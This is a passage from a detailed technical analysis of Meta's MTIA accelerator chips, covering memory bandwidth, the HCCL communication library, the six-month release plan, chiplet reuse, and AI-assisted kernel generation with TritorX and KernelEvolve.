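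In practice, a chip serves many users at once, and they share each read of the parameters. If MTIA 400 generates a token for each of 100 users in one pass, it reads the 140 GB only once. The arithmetic time grows to 4.7 milliseconds, which is still less than a third of the reading time.

But the chip also has to keep a key-value cache for each user, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that users can't share this cache as they share the parameters, and that in long conversations it can take up as much memory as the model or more. If each of the 100 users has a 1.4 GB cache, the chip has to read another 140 GB on each pass, which then takes 30 milliseconds instead of 15. The model and caches would also nearly fill MTIA 400's 288 GB, so memory capacity limits the number of users as well.

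These times are lower limits, and fast chips often take much longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested the same calculation on four Nvidia GPUs, using models with seven to eight billion parameters and one user at a time. The slowest GPU reached about 81% of its 0.3 TB/s bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27% of its 3.35 TB/s. Fixed delays presumably take up a larger share of each step when reading from memory is quick. A larger model or more users would give a fast chip more to read in each step, so the shortfall should be smaller in a busy data center. Still, MTIA 500's users are unlikely to see the full benefit of its bandwidth, which is eight times that of an H100.

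Compute still matters because processing the user's prompt depends mainly on arithmetic. Meta increased MX4 compute by 75% in MTIA 450 to speed up mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It also added circuits for language-model operations that had been slowing the chip down, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. MTIA 450 can also mix low-precision formats without the delay of converting between them in software.

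On paper, the bandwidth compares well with other companies' chips. Tom's Hardware gives 7.37 TB/s for Google's Ironwood and 4.9 TB/s for Amazon's Trainium3, both released in 2025. xpu.pub finds that MTIA 400 exceeds Nvidia's Blackwell in bandwidth and in peak 4-bit and 8-bit compute. MTIA 450 would have 2.5 times the bandwidth of Ironwood. Meta wrote that this was much higher than in "existing leading commercial products", but it was comparing a chip for 2027 with what customers could buy in March 2026. By the time MTIA 450 is in wide use, competitors will probably have newer chips too.

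### From recommendation models to generative AI

Meta's intended use for MTIA also changed across the four chips. When its engineers designed MTIA 300, ranking and recommendation were the company's dominant AI workload. Communication between chips limits the training of ranking and recommendation models, so Meta put memory bandwidth and networking ahead of compute (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026, *HCCL*). MTIA 300's scale-up domain has only 16 chips, so it needs more bandwidth to chips outside that domain. It can send them 200 GB/s, twice as much as any of the later three chips.

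Meta kept MTIA 400 suitable for recommendation models but added the compute, four-bit format and 72-chip domain that large language models need. As a result, MTIA 400 can do about 650 operations in eight-bit formats for every byte it reads from memory, up from about 200 for MTIA 300. This higher ratio is good for processing prompts, but most of the compute sits idle when the chip generates tokens. The ratio drops to 380 in MTIA 450.

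Meta listed MTIA 400 as a general-purpose chip and wrote in its newsroom post that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 could all handle every kind of workload. In the same post, however, it said it would mainly use all three for generative AI inference into 2027. Song told Cherney that inference demand was "exploding at the moment" and that Meta was concentrating on it for now.

He also spoke to CNBC that day. According to TrendForce's *Meta’s In-House AI Chip Push*, which summarizes the interview, Meta intended the three chips for tasks such as generating images and videos from users' prompts, not for training very large language models. Meta's technical post, however, mentions that MTIA 450 and 500 could support generative AI training "as needed". The two accounts are compatible, but the interview is probably the better guide to Meta's plans for the chips, because the company's attempt at a chip for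 training large models had just failed.

The argument for specializing is mainly about cost. Meta wrote that vendors build mainstream GPUs for the hardest job, training very large models, so customers who use them for inference pay for capabilities they don't need. Meta is the only customer for its chips, so it can leave those capabilities out. Doing so "really allows us to drive down cost," Song told Griffin and Ludlow. But Griffin and Ludlow also note that taking a chip from design to manufacturing can cost billions of dollars, and that a custom chip usually pays off only if the company uses many of them and keeps them busy. Producing four chips in two years means paying much of that cost four times, although the chips share many parts.

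TrendForce reports that Meta expects each of the chips to last more than five years. If Meta kept releasing a new one every six months, it would eventually have about ten generations in service at once, and its engineers would have to keep software working on all of them.

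## MTIA 300: the chip already in use in March 2026

MTIA 300 is the first chip Meta designed for training recommendation models, and it was the only one of the four chips on the March roadmap already in production use. Meta explained how it works a few months later, in a paper the MTIA team presented at ISCA 2026, which opened on June 27. In August, Bland and colleagues published a paper on the chip's communication software, and Krishnamurthy and Bland wrote a shorter engineering post. Meta doesn't sell the chip, so nearly all the measurements come from Meta itself.

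### The parts of the chip

MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of HBM in a single package. ServeTheHome reports a compute die on TSMC's 3-nanometer node and a 5-nanometer die for input and output. This limits the 3-nanometer node to the part that benefits most from it.

The compute chiplet contains 72 processing elements in a 12-by-6 grid, only eight more than MTIA 200 had. It also has a few spares so that Meta can still use a chip with some faulty elements. Each element has circuits for multiplying matrices, a unit for other mathematical functions, two small general-purpose cores, and hardware for moving data and combining results with other elements.

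For the MTIA 300, Meta replaced the LPDDR memory of its earlier chips with 216 GB of HBM, which raised bandwidth by a factor of 30. Peak 16-bit compute rose by a factor of only 3.4, a balance that suits recommendation models.

Each network chiplet contains six network interface controllers (NICs), the devices that send and receive data over a network. In a typical GPU server, the NICs sit outside the GPU's package, and data reaches them over a shared connection called PCIe. On MTIA 300, the NICs can read and write the chip's memory without crossing PCIe. Each NIC carries 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, so the chip's twelve NICs can together carry 1.2 TB/s.

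Meta can connect each NIC either to the switches inside a rack or to those between racks. Bland and colleagues describe an initial setup with eight NICs for traffic within the rack, two for traffic between racks and two in reserve. If the models change, Meta can rewire the network and keep the chip, which is useful because the design started from a forecast about two years old.

The chip also has 16 message engines, which handle communication. Each contains an interface to the NICs, a small processor core that works through a list of instructions, and a near-memory compute block that copies and adds numbers. Together the compute blocks can process 2.8 TB/s, more than twice what the NICs can deliver, so the additions don't slow the network.

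### What the chips exchange during training

When Meta trains a recommendation model on many chips, each chip holds some of the embedding tables and a full copy of the rest of the model. Each chip also gets a share of the training examples, such as records of which posts people saw and whether they clicked on them. To process an example, a chip usually needs rows from tables on other chips.

Engineers call an exchange that involves the whole group of chips a collective. Three kinds take up most of the communication in the workloads that Bland and colleagues analyzed:

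| Collective | What happens | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| AllToAllv | Each chip sends different data to every other chip, in varying amounts | Delivering rows from the embedding tables |
| AllReduce | The chips add up their numbers, and each receives the total | Combining gradients |
| AllGather | Each chip receives a copy of every other chip's data | Updating the model's parameters |

AllToAllv takes the most time, but AllReduce is a better example of what the message engines do because it includes arithmetic. A gradient is a number that indicates how to change a parameter to reduce the model's error. Suppose four chips have processed different examples and computed gradients of 2, 5, 1 and 4 for the same parameter. All four need the total, 12, so they make the same change and their copies of the model stay identical.

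A real model has many such numbers, and sending all of them to one chip would overload it. Instead, the chips can form a ring and each divide their list of gradients into four parts. In each step, every chip sends one part to the next chip, which adds its own numbers. After three steps, each chip has the finished total for one part. The chips then pass those totals around the ring in three more steps. Each chip sends six parts, or 1.5 times the length of its own list.

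### The exchange on a GPU

Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, runs this exchange on the GPU itself:

1. The GPU finishes computing some gradients, and an NCCL kernel starts alongside the kernels that do the training.
2. The NCCL kernel occupies some of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that also do the training arithmetic.
3. These multiprocessors send a request to a NIC, which transmits the first part of the gradients to the next GPU.
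4. When a part arrives from the previous GPU, the multiprocessors add it to their own numbers and request the next transfer.
5. The multiprocessors become available for training again only when the exchange is over.

NCCL uses a small number of the GPU's multiprocessors, which leaves slightly fewer to compute more gradients in the meantime.

Krishnamurthy and Bland mention a second bottleneck, in which the server's CPU has to mediate between the GPU and the network. But Bland and colleagues describe NCCL kernels that send requests directly to the NIC, so the competition for multiprocessors is the stronger argument for Meta's design.

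*Enabling Compute-Communication Overlap in Distributed Deep Learning Training Platforms* (2020) described the same competition for compute cores well before MTIA 300 and proposed separate hardware to avoid it. Nvidia's SHARP, which adds up numbers in the network's switches, and BlueField, a programmable network processor, also move some of this work off the compute cores. Meta's message engines differ mainly in their location, inside the chip's package, where they work directly on its memory.

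### The exchange on MTIA 300

Meta wrote its own library for the chip, the Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL). It prepares the whole exchange in advance:

1. The server's CPU writes out every send, receive and addition, along with which of them must wait for which. It copies these lists into the chip's memory, usually while the chip is still busy with earlier work.
2. Once the gradients are ready, a control core on the chip distributes the lists among the message engines.
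3. A message engine sends the first request to a NIC, which reads the gradients from HBM and transmits them to the next chip.
4. When a part arrives from the previous chip, the NIC signals the message engine, and the near-memory compute block adds the two sets of numbers. It adds 16-bit numbers at 32-bit precision and then rounds the result.
5. The message engine requests the next transfer, and so on until every chip has the totals.

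The processing elements do none of this work, so they can keep computing gradients. The server's CPU isn't involved either once it has copied the lists.

Suppose, for illustration, that computing the gradients takes 10 milliseconds and exchanging them takes 6. Doing one after the other would take 16 milliseconds. A GPU that does both at once, but computes 20% more slowly during the exchange, would need 11.2 milliseconds. If message engines cut that slowdown to 0.5%, the step would take 10.03 milliseconds. Most of the saving in this example comes from doing both jobs at once, which GPUs can also do. The message engines then shorten the step by about another 10%.

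HCCL connects to PyTorch, which Meta's developers use to write their models, through the same interfaces as other communication libraries, so developers can keep calling the usual collectives.

### The loss of compute speed

The 0.5% comes from a test on 16 chips, which is one full rack. Bland and colleagues kept all the processing elements busy with a large matrix multiplication while running 100 collectives in a row. The multiplication slowed by at most about one trillion operations per second, or roughly 0.5%. They attribute the loss to the NICs, which share memory with the processing elements.

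These two figures imply a speed of around 200 trillion operations per second, only a third of the chip's BF16 peak. The test may have used a slower number format, or something else may have kept the multiplication far below the peak. Either way, the result shows that communication barely slows this multiplication. A job that depends on memory bandwidth, such as looking up embeddings, might slow down more, because it competes with the NICs for that bandwidth.

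The figure for GPUs is much less precise. Krishnamurthy and Bland write that traditional GPUs "can see over 20% degradation", without specifying a model, job size or workload. InfoQ's *Meta Expands Its Custom Silicon Strategy From Compute Into Networking* (2026) describes this as a Meta measurement of the GPU it used for comparison, which goes further than the post. It is safer to read the 20% as what can happen on a GPU than as the result of a matching test.

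### Speed within a rack and beyond it

In a benchmark, HCCL reached up to 940 GB/s per chip within one rack. Krishnamurthy and Bland report this under a heading about performance in production, and InfoQ repeats it as a production figure. Bland and colleagues ran each collective 1,000 times in a row after 100 warm-up runs. They left out the time for copying instructions to the chip and scheduling them, because a real training job would normally do this while other work is running. The 940 GB/s is therefore close to the best the hardware can do.

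It is also more than the 800 GB/s that eight NICs can carry. Krishnamurthy and Bland give limits of 1 TB/s within the rack and 200 GB/s between racks, which together equal the capacity of all twelve NICs. Bland and colleagues also put the chip's bandwidth within the rack at 2.2 times that of Nvidia's H100 GPU. The H100's links carry 450 GB/s in each direction, so this is also about 1 TB/s. Meta probably connected the two reserve NICs to the rack's network for these tests, although the setup described in the paper has only eight NICs there.

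Outside the rack, each chip has just 200 GB/s, and how much this matters depends on the collective. With AllGather, all the chips need the same data, so data from other racks has to enter a rack only once. With 128 chips in eight racks, each chip needs 112 pieces of data from other racks, but it can fetch seven of them and get the rest from the 15 other chips in its rack. HCCL uses the faster links within the rack this way, and AllGather reached 838 GB/s on 128 chips.

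The trick doesn't work for AllToAllv, where each chip needs different data. If every chip sends equal amounts to all the others, the share that has to leave the rack sets a limit on the speed:

| Chips in the job | Share of data leaving the rack | Highest possible speed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 1,000 GB/s |
| 32 | 50% | 400 GB/s |
| 64 | 75% | 267 GB/s |
| 128 | 88% | 229 GB/s |
| 256 | 94% | 213 GB/s |

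These limits come from dividing 200 GB/s by the share of traffic that leaves the rack. Since AllToAllv takes the most communication time in recommendation models, the 940 GB/s figure is a poor guide to bandwidth in a large training job.

### Communication 3.9 times faster than on GPUs

Krishnamurthy and Bland compared MTIA 300 with GPUs by training a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 accelerators. Total communication time was 3.9 times shorter on MTIA 300 than on what they call the equivalent GPU cluster. They don't name the GPU or explain how the cluster was equivalent.

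Bland and colleagues report that the MTIA team's ISCA paper compared MTIA 300 with a GPU, most likely the H100, on various workloads. In the results they reproduce for collectives, MTIA 300 had a clear lead with 16 or more accelerators or with messages over 16 megabytes. They attribute this to the higher bandwidth within its scale-up domain and to the domain's larger size, 16 chips instead of the usual eight GPUs in a server.

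In a job with 40 accelerators, a larger domain substantially reduces the share of AllToAllv data that has to use the slower network. With eight GPUs to a server, 80% of the data has to leave the server. With 16 chips to a rack, the share that has to leave the rack is 60% for chips in a full rack.

By the same reasoning, a newer GPU would probably do much better. The H100 dates from 2022, and by March 2026 Nvidia was selling systems with 72 of its Blackwell GPUs in one scale-up domain. All 40 accelerators would fit into that domain, so none of the data would have to leave it. I therefore don't expect the 3.9 to hold against Blackwell, though it may be a fair measure of what MTIA 300 gained over the GPUs Meta already had.

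### What this means for total training time

Some communication during training happens while the chip is computing, so only communication that keeps the chip waiting adds to the total time. *MAD-Max Beyond Single-Node* (2023), a study of large-scale training, found that 14–32% of GPU hours went to communication with no computation running at the same time.

If this waiting time shrank by a factor of 3.9 and everything else took as long as before, total training time would fall by 10% at the lower end of that range and 24% at the upper end, making training 1.12 to 1.31 times as fast. Even if communication were instant, training would be at most 1.47 times as fast. These percentages come from older hardware and may not match Meta's current models, but they show that a 3.9-fold gain in communication would speed up training by much less than 3.9 times.

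The rest of the training may also take more or less time than before. MTIA 300 has a BF16 peak of 0.6 PFLOPS, compared with about 1 PFLOPS for the H100, so heavy matrix arithmetic could well be slower, but its memory bandwidth is 1.8 times as high. At Hot Chips, Meta reported a speedup of over 1.8 times in both the forward and the backward pass, which ServeTheHome attributes partly to memory and cache bandwidth. The notes don't specify which operations this covers. Because the speedup is so close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, it may well be for embedding lookups, compared with an H100.

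ServeTheHome reports that MTIA 300 performs on par with GPUs overall, at a competitive total cost of ownership. This result is much more modest than the 3.9 and 1.8 figures, and probably the most useful one for judging the chip. It also fits Meta's March post, in which Meta calls MTIA 300 cost-effective and presents MTIA 400 as the first MTIA chip with raw performance to rival the leading commercial products.

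The communication figures don't include some possible efficiency gains. Krishnamurthy and Bland note that 216 GB of memory lets each chip process more examples at a time, so a job needs fewer chips and less communication. Each accelerator is also paired with one CPU, which can do some of the calculations for updating the parameters. The fast network lets Meta send numbers at higher precision instead of shortening them to save bandwidth.

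### Small messages

The H100 still tends to be faster with small messages, probably because MTIA 300 needs a fixed time to start each collective. Its control core takes about 2.9 microseconds to hand out the work. That delay is noticeable but tolerable for a 16-megabyte message, which takes about 17 microseconds to send at 940 GB/s. A 64-kilobyte message takes less than a tenth of a microsecond to send, so the fixed time makes up nearly all of the total.

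This isn't much of a problem for training recommendation models, where most communication consists of medium and large messages. It is more serious for inference, where chips often exchange small amounts of data while a user waits for the answer.

One way Meta reduced the delay was to have the chip write each request straight into the NIC. This saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation because the NIC doesn't have to fetch the request from memory. Storing requests in the NIC's own small memory limits how many connections a chip can have, but Bland and colleagues found that their workloads stayed well below the limit.

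HCCL can also schedule a collective before its data is ready. The message engines then prepare and wait for a signal from the processing elements. In one example, a collective scheduled this way took 123 microseconds in total but delayed the computation for only 31.

For the smallest messages, Bland and colleagues wrote versions of AllReduce and AllToAllv that run on the processing elements instead of the message engines, much as NCCL runs on a GPU's multiprocessors. These finished in under six microseconds. The message engines are evidently best for large transfers, and the later chips, which Meta intends mainly for inference, will need both methods.

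### When Meta started using the chip

Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta was testing a chip, presumably MTIA 300. The Taipei Times (2025) version of the story said the test began after the chip's first tape-out. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would expand production rapidly if the test went well.

Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the January 28, 2026 earnings call that the company would extend MTIA to core ranking and recommendation training in the first quarter, in addition to the inference it was already running. By March 11, Meta was describing MTIA 300 as in production for this kind of training, and xpu.pub wrote that the chip had entered production recently. Production use therefore probably started in the six weeks between those dates, though Meta may have trained some less important models on the chip earlier.

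MTIA 300 entered service in the first quarter of 2026, so the planned dates for the four chips average about six months apart. The March announcement had left this spacing unclear.

MTIA 300 took longer to reach production than MTIA 200. About 10 to 12 months passed between the report of its test deployment and production use, while MTIA 200 took less than nine months from first silicon, an earlier starting point. The longer time isn't surprising, because MTIA 300 was Meta's first training chip, its first with HBM and its first with built-in networking, and Meta also had to write HCCL for it. The time would have been enough for a respin, although there is no sign that Meta needed one.

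Later chips reuse the message engines and build on HCCL, so Meta shouldn't have to do all of this again. But it does need people who know the software, and 15 of the HCCL paper's 66 authors had left Meta by the time the paper came out.

### How many chips, and for which models

Meta hasn't published how many MTIA 300 chips it has installed. The MTIA 300 can't have made up much of the total Meta gave in March, which was hundreds of thousands of chips across the MTIA family, because it had probably been in production for six weeks at most. InfoQ describes the chips in that total as inference chips.

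The HCCL paper gives a rough idea of how Meta uses the chip. Bland and colleagues analyzed real training jobs on 40 and on 256 accelerators. A 256-chip job fills 16 racks, so Meta must have at least that many racks.

Meta has not named the models either, and it has given the size of only one, which has 150 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, that model takes up 600 GB, which would fit into the memory of three chips, so Meta presumably used 40 to train it faster. Meta was still using GPUs for at least one of its most important models shortly before MTIA 300 went into production. Li said on the January call that in the last quarter of 2025 Meta had doubled the number of GPUs for training GEM, its large model for ranking ads.

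## How Meta plans to produce a new chip every six months

Meta develops several chips at once and reuses as much as it can from each chip in the next. Developing them in parallel is enough, in principle, to release a chip every six months. Reuse lowers the cost of this parallel development and gets new ideas into the data centers sooner.

### Four designs at once

With a lead time of two years and a release every six months, Meta needs to have four chips in progress at any time. The timeline below applies this to its planned dates. It is idealized, with a year for design, six months for tape-out and testing samples, and six months for manufacture and installation:

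| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 | Second half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Samples | Manufacture | In service | In service | In service | In service |
| MTIA 400 | Design | Samples | Manufacture | In service | In service | In service |
| MTIA 450 | Design | Design | Samples | Manufacture | In service | In service |
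| MTIA 500 | – | Design | Design | Samples | Manufacture | In service |
| Next chip, at the same pace | – | – | Design | Design | Samples | Manufacture |

In September 2026, Meta had three of these chips at different stages. It planned to start manufacturing MTIA 400 that month, according to Paul and colleagues. 杨 reported that the first 12 samples of MTIA 450 had arrived from TSMC on September 1 and that the design of MTIA 500 was about a month from completion. All three chips were somewhat behind the idealized timeline, but the spacing between the last two was about right. If MTIA 450 spent the usual three to six months in tape-out, Meta sent its design to TSMC between March and June, four to eight months before it expected to finish designing MTIA 500.

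Ma and colleagues also mention two later Meta chip projects, MTIA 600 and Phoebe. Phoebe would use technology from Rivos and is due to tape out in 2028.

### What the overlap demands

Meta can work on four chips at once without four complete teams, because different specialists work on a chip at different stages. Based on MTIA's earlier history, a chip takes roughly nine to 12 months of work before tape-out and 12 to 15 months after it. At one chip every six months, Meta would have 1.5 to two chips in design and two to 2.5 in manufacture or testing. It therefore needs about two design teams, each of which starts on a new chip when its last one goes to the factory.

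This plan works only if designers don't have to return to earlier chips. Song said that tests of MTIA 450 had found no obvious design flaws but that months of debugging and optimization remained, 杨 reported. Some of that work took place while Meta was finishing MTIA 500.

Meta may find it harder to keep its chip teams together than to hire enough people. Ma and colleagues report that some of its chip engineers have left since the start of 2026 for startups and for companies such as Arm and Nvidia. They also report that Meta reviews performance every six months and cuts the bottom 10% to 15% of employees, which they argue rewards quick, visible results. An engineer would go through four reviews before a chip reached the data centers, so careful work whose benefits appear only at the end could go unrewarded.

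Six-month releases also require at least two tape-outs a year, each costing tens of millions of dollars. A chip made of chiplets can require many more, since each new chiplet design needs its own tape-out. A chip like MTIA 400 has three types of chiplet. If Meta redesigned all three for every release, it would need six tape-outs a year, compared with two if it changed only the compute chiplet.

The test labs also have to handle chips with overlapping schedules. Testing MTIA 400 took only six weeks, but if debugging a chip takes longer than six months, the next chip's samples arrive before the lab has finished. Meta then needs boards, test racks and engineers for both chips.

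### How soon a new idea can reach a chip

Suppose a new kind of AI model appears and needs a hardware feature that no current design has. On average, Meta has to wait half a release interval for the next design to start, and then the full lead time for that chip to arrive:

| | Lead time | Release interval | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow releases | 24 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Overlapping designs | 24 months | 6 months | 27 months |
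| Overlapping designs, with a feature added halfway through | 12 months | 6 months | 15 months |

Releasing a chip every six months instead of every two years cuts the wait between releases by three quarters. Adding a feature to a chip already in development saves another 12 months, but this is only possible if the feature affects a small part of the chip and engineers can leave the rest alone.

Meta argues that its chiplets allow this because engineers can upgrade each one separately and so make improvements "in months rather than years". But a change in silicon probably takes about a year at minimum, since going from tape-out to production takes 12 to 15 months by the earlier estimate. Meta hasn't published how late it changed any of the four designs.

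### Reusing chiplets

The four chips have a similar structure, with compute chiplets in the middle, HBM stacks beside them and two network chiplets. MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, MTIA 400 has two, and MTIA 500 has four smaller ones in a two-by-two arrangement. Starting with MTIA 400, a separate chiplet connects the chip to the server's CPU, so Meta can redesign the compute chiplet without changing that connection. Meta can also keep the other chiplets on an older process node than the compute chiplet, as it does in MTIA 300.

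MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets where MTIA 300 has one, and the chiplets are a new design. According to ServeTheHome, each has a grid of eight by six processing elements, plus a spare row. The chip therefore has 96 working elements, a third more than the 72 in MTIA 300, but delivers five times the compute. Each element must deliver about 3.75 times as much compute, and ServeTheHome attributes much of the gain to more densely packed multiplication circuits.

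Meta evidently changed less in the communication hardware. MTIA 400's links within the rack carry 1.2 TB/s, the same as the combined capacity of the twelve network controllers in MTIA 300. The blocks that add up numbers during communication process 128 bytes per clock cycle, which is also the figure Krishnamurthy and Bland give for MTIA 300. Meta may therefore have kept the network chiplets almost unchanged and connected all of their capacity to the network within the rack. MTIA 400's traffic to other racks goes through a PCIe switch instead.

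MTIA 450 almost certainly has a new compute chiplet as well. It has new circuits for language models, and its memory has twice the bandwidth at the same capacity, which suggests a newer generation of HBM and new circuits to control it. Meta is most likely to reuse the network and host chiplets, but it hasn't said which chiplets are identical.

MTIA 500's smaller compute chiplets should be easier to manufacture, because a defect spoils less silicon. If defects were scattered at random, with an average of 0.1 per square centimeter, about 45% of chiplets measuring eight square centimeters would have none, compared with 67% of chiplets half that size. These sizes are only illustrative, and in both cases the spare processing elements would keep some defective chiplets usable. The drawback is a more complicated package, since data has to cross between four chiplets instead of two.

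### One rack for three chips

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share a chassis, a rack and the network that connects the racks. According to ServeTheHome, each tray holds four MTIA 400 chips, so the 72 chips in a scale-up domain fill 18 trays. Meta can develop and test the shared hardware once and install later chips in the same design. MTIA 300 used a different system with 16 chips to a rack, so Meta will first see how much time the shared rack saves with MTIA 450.

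Some of the savings come from experience operating the rack. For example, Meta could cut the power budget of its MTIA 200 racks only after it had measurements from production. With a shared rack, engineers can apply such measurements to the next chip, although they still have to allow for its higher power use.

The cooling is also meant to speed up installation. MTIA 400 can use air-assisted liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat away from the chips and fans blow that heat into the room. Meta wrote that this lets it deploy the chips quickly in older data centers without a liquid supply. The same rack can also connect to a building's own liquid cooling.

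The chips all fit the same rack, but a full rack of MTIA 500 chips draws about 40% more power than a full rack of MTIA 400 chips. A hall with 10 megawatts available for the chips alone could hold 115 racks of MTIA 400 but only 81 of MTIA 500. Using MTIA 500 would roughly double the hall's total memory bandwidth, although each chip has three times as much. TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026), in its summary of a longer analysis, lists "disciplined power scaling" among Meta's bets, along with chiplets and stable workloads.

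Larger scale-up domains could also make the shared design harder to keep. If MTIA 500 goes beyond 72 chips in a domain, Meta could link several existing racks, but it would need more fast connections between them, so it might have to change part of the network.

### Software that carries over

Meta wrote that its developers don't have to rewrite their PyTorch models for MTIA. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, identifies operations it can combine and generates kernels for them in the open-source language Triton. MTIA's own compiler then translates the Triton code into instructions for the chip. To serve language models, Meta uses vLLM, an open-source program that groups users' requests so that the chip can process them together. A plug-in replaces vLLM's most important operations with versions for MTIA.

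Most of this software can stay the same when the chip changes, but adapting Triton to MTIA took a lot of work. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Triton for MTIA* how they did it for MTIA 200. Triton was designed for GPUs, which run many threads that each handle individual numbers. The GPU hardware decides which threads to run and what to keep in fast memory. On MTIA 200, small processor cores send commands to specialized circuits that work on whole blocks of numbers, and the software has to move data into fast memory and order the commands to keep the circuits busy. The engineers therefore wrote a new compiler and added a few MTIA-specific commands to the language for when the compiler's choices weren't good enough.

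The resulting kernels were about as fast as code that experts wrote by hand in C++, a lower-level language. For matrix multiplication, they reached over 80% of the chip's theoretical limit. Zhu and colleagues report that Meta uses Triton kernels in about 60 types of production model on MTIA 200, where they account for half of the layers. The number of these model types tripled between the first and second quarters of 2025.

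Zhu and colleagues also tried moving 16 existing Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA 200. Eleven worked well enough without a rewrite, three needed minor changes, and two needed a different approach to optimization. Some kernels also gave wrong results because they relied on certain GPUs filling unused memory with zeros, which MTIA doesn't do. Moving from one MTIA chip to the next is probably easier than moving from a GPU, so most kernels should still work on each new chip. But Zhu and colleagues tested only MTIA 200, which has no HBM and balances compute and memory quite differently from the newer chips.

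The effect on whole models can be much smaller than the effect on individual kernels. In one recommendation model, automatically generated kernels were 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced, but the model processed only 4% more requests.

### Why a missing kernel can stop a launch

Slow kernels waste some of a chip's performance, but a missing one can prevent Meta from moving a model to the chip. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper from Meta, explains why this happens often with ad models. Besides matrix multiplication, these models use over 200 operations to prepare data, such as sorting a person's age into a bracket or shortening a list of posts. If the chip lacks a kernel for one of these operations, Meta has to either wait for someone to write it or send that part of the work to separate CPU servers.

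Using separate servers adds delay to a system that has to answer in under 100 milliseconds. For one production model on MTIA, 99% of requests took no more than 61 milliseconds when the program sending the request prepared the data itself. With an extra tier of CPU servers, that figure rose to 97 milliseconds. The team calculates that the additional network traffic alone added 10 to 20 milliseconds.

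According to *KernelEvolve*, an expert takes two to eight weeks to write an optimized kernel for a particular chip, so one person would need between eight and 31 years to write 200. The team assumes that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. With a new MTIA chip every six months, the work would be needed around two to three times as often. Not every kernel needs rewriting for every chip, but writing them all by hand would clearly be too slow for Meta's schedule.

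### AI systems that write kernels

Meta has built two AI systems to do much of this work. The first, TritorX, tries to cover as many operations as possible and doesn't optimize them for speed. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, describe how it writes a kernel:

1. A language model receives PyTorch's description of the operation and three handwritten examples of other kernels.
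2. It writes a kernel in Triton, along with the code that connects the kernel to PyTorch.
3. A checking program rejects invalid code. It also rejects code that merely calls an existing PyTorch function instead of carrying out the operation itself.
4. The kernel runs on an MTIA chip, and TritorX compares the results with those of a CPU.
5. If something goes wrong, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to 15 times in each of three attempts.

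Hammond and colleagues gave TritorX 568 operations, after excluding some that MTIA doesn't support, such as arithmetic with complex numbers, and some that were impractical to test. Over several runs, TritorX produced kernels that passed every test for 481 of the 568 operations (84.7%). The best single run with the standard setup reached 72%. With 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished in two hours, and the most difficult operations took another six to eight.

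The most useful result for Meta's schedule comes from a test in which Hammond and colleagues ran TritorX on a software simulation of a future MTIA chip. TritorX produced working kernels for 73.1% of the operations in a single run. The researchers passed the failures and missing features on to the compiler and chip engineers. Problems found before tape-out cost far less to fix than problems found in finished silicon, and many of the kernels can be ready when the first samples arrive.

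Tests like these don't guarantee a working model. On four complete models, TritorX covered 80% to 87% of the operations. Engineers would have to provide the rest another way, and a single missing operation can delay a launch.

The second system, KernelEvolve, also searches for faster kernels. It starts with one version, prompts a language model for changes, and stores the results as branches of a tree. Each version's score is its speed relative to PyTorch's compiled code, or zero if its output is wrong. The system then selects which branches to develop further. Commercial language models such as Claude and GPT-5 were presumably trained on little or no code for MTIA, so KernelEvolve looks up the chip's rules in a database and adds them to the prompt.

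KernelEvolve solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test. It also produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three kinds of hardware, including MTIA. This success rate is higher than TritorX's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Hammond and colleagues tested TritorX on over three times as many operations and used different language models.

In Meta's applications, the kernels were between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The 17-fold gain was for one operation used in training on MTIA, and two data-preparation operations became about four and nine times as fast. PyTorch's standard code is easier to beat than a kernel an expert has already tuned, so the time saved may matter more for a new chip. *KernelEvolve* reports that development time fell from weeks to hours, and that the system runs continuously in production.

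An early result also suggests that the software carries over to a chip for generative AI. According to 杨, engineers ran Meta's own models on MTIA 450 on the first day of testing. Meta took days to get its traffic running on MTIA 200, but that is harder than running a model in a lab.

### How other companies' intervals compare

The public launches of other companies' recent chips mostly support the lower end of the one to two years that Meta calls usual for the industry:

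| Company | Recent launches | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell (March 2024), Blackwell Ultra (March 2025), Rubin (January 2026) | 12 and 10 months |
| AMD | MI300X (December 2023), MI325X (October 2024), MI350 (June 2025) | 10 and 8 months |
| Google | Trillium (May 2024), Ironwood (April 2025) | 11 months |
| Amazon | Trainium2 (December 2024), Trainium3 (December 2025) | 12 months |
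| Microsoft | Maia 100 (November 2023), Maia 200 (January 2026) | 26 months |
| Meta, planned | MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 | About 6 months |

Companies launch chips at different stages, and some of these chips reached data centers months later. AMD's intervals also don't stay this short. In July 2026, 13 months after MI350, Ma and colleagues still described AMD's next chip, MI450, as upcoming.

If Meta keeps to its plan, it will release chips about twice as often as Nvidia, Google or Amazon, and over four times as often as Microsoft. Its task is easier than Nvidia's or AMD's in one respect, because it can design a chip for its own models and racks, while they have to support many customers with different software and data centers.

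### Generations or revisions

Some of the chips in the table are revisions of the previous chip. Blackwell Ultra is Blackwell with more memory and faster four-bit arithmetic, and MI325X is an MI300X with more and faster memory. Without Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's interval grows to 22 months. Meta's six-month interval should also be checked for revisions counted as new chips.

MTIA 450 is best described as a revision of MTIA 400 for generative AI inference. It differs mainly in memory bandwidth and four-bit arithmetic, and it goes into the same rack. The revision still requires new silicon and substantial engineering, and the extra bandwidth may matter more for generating text than any other change Meta could have made.

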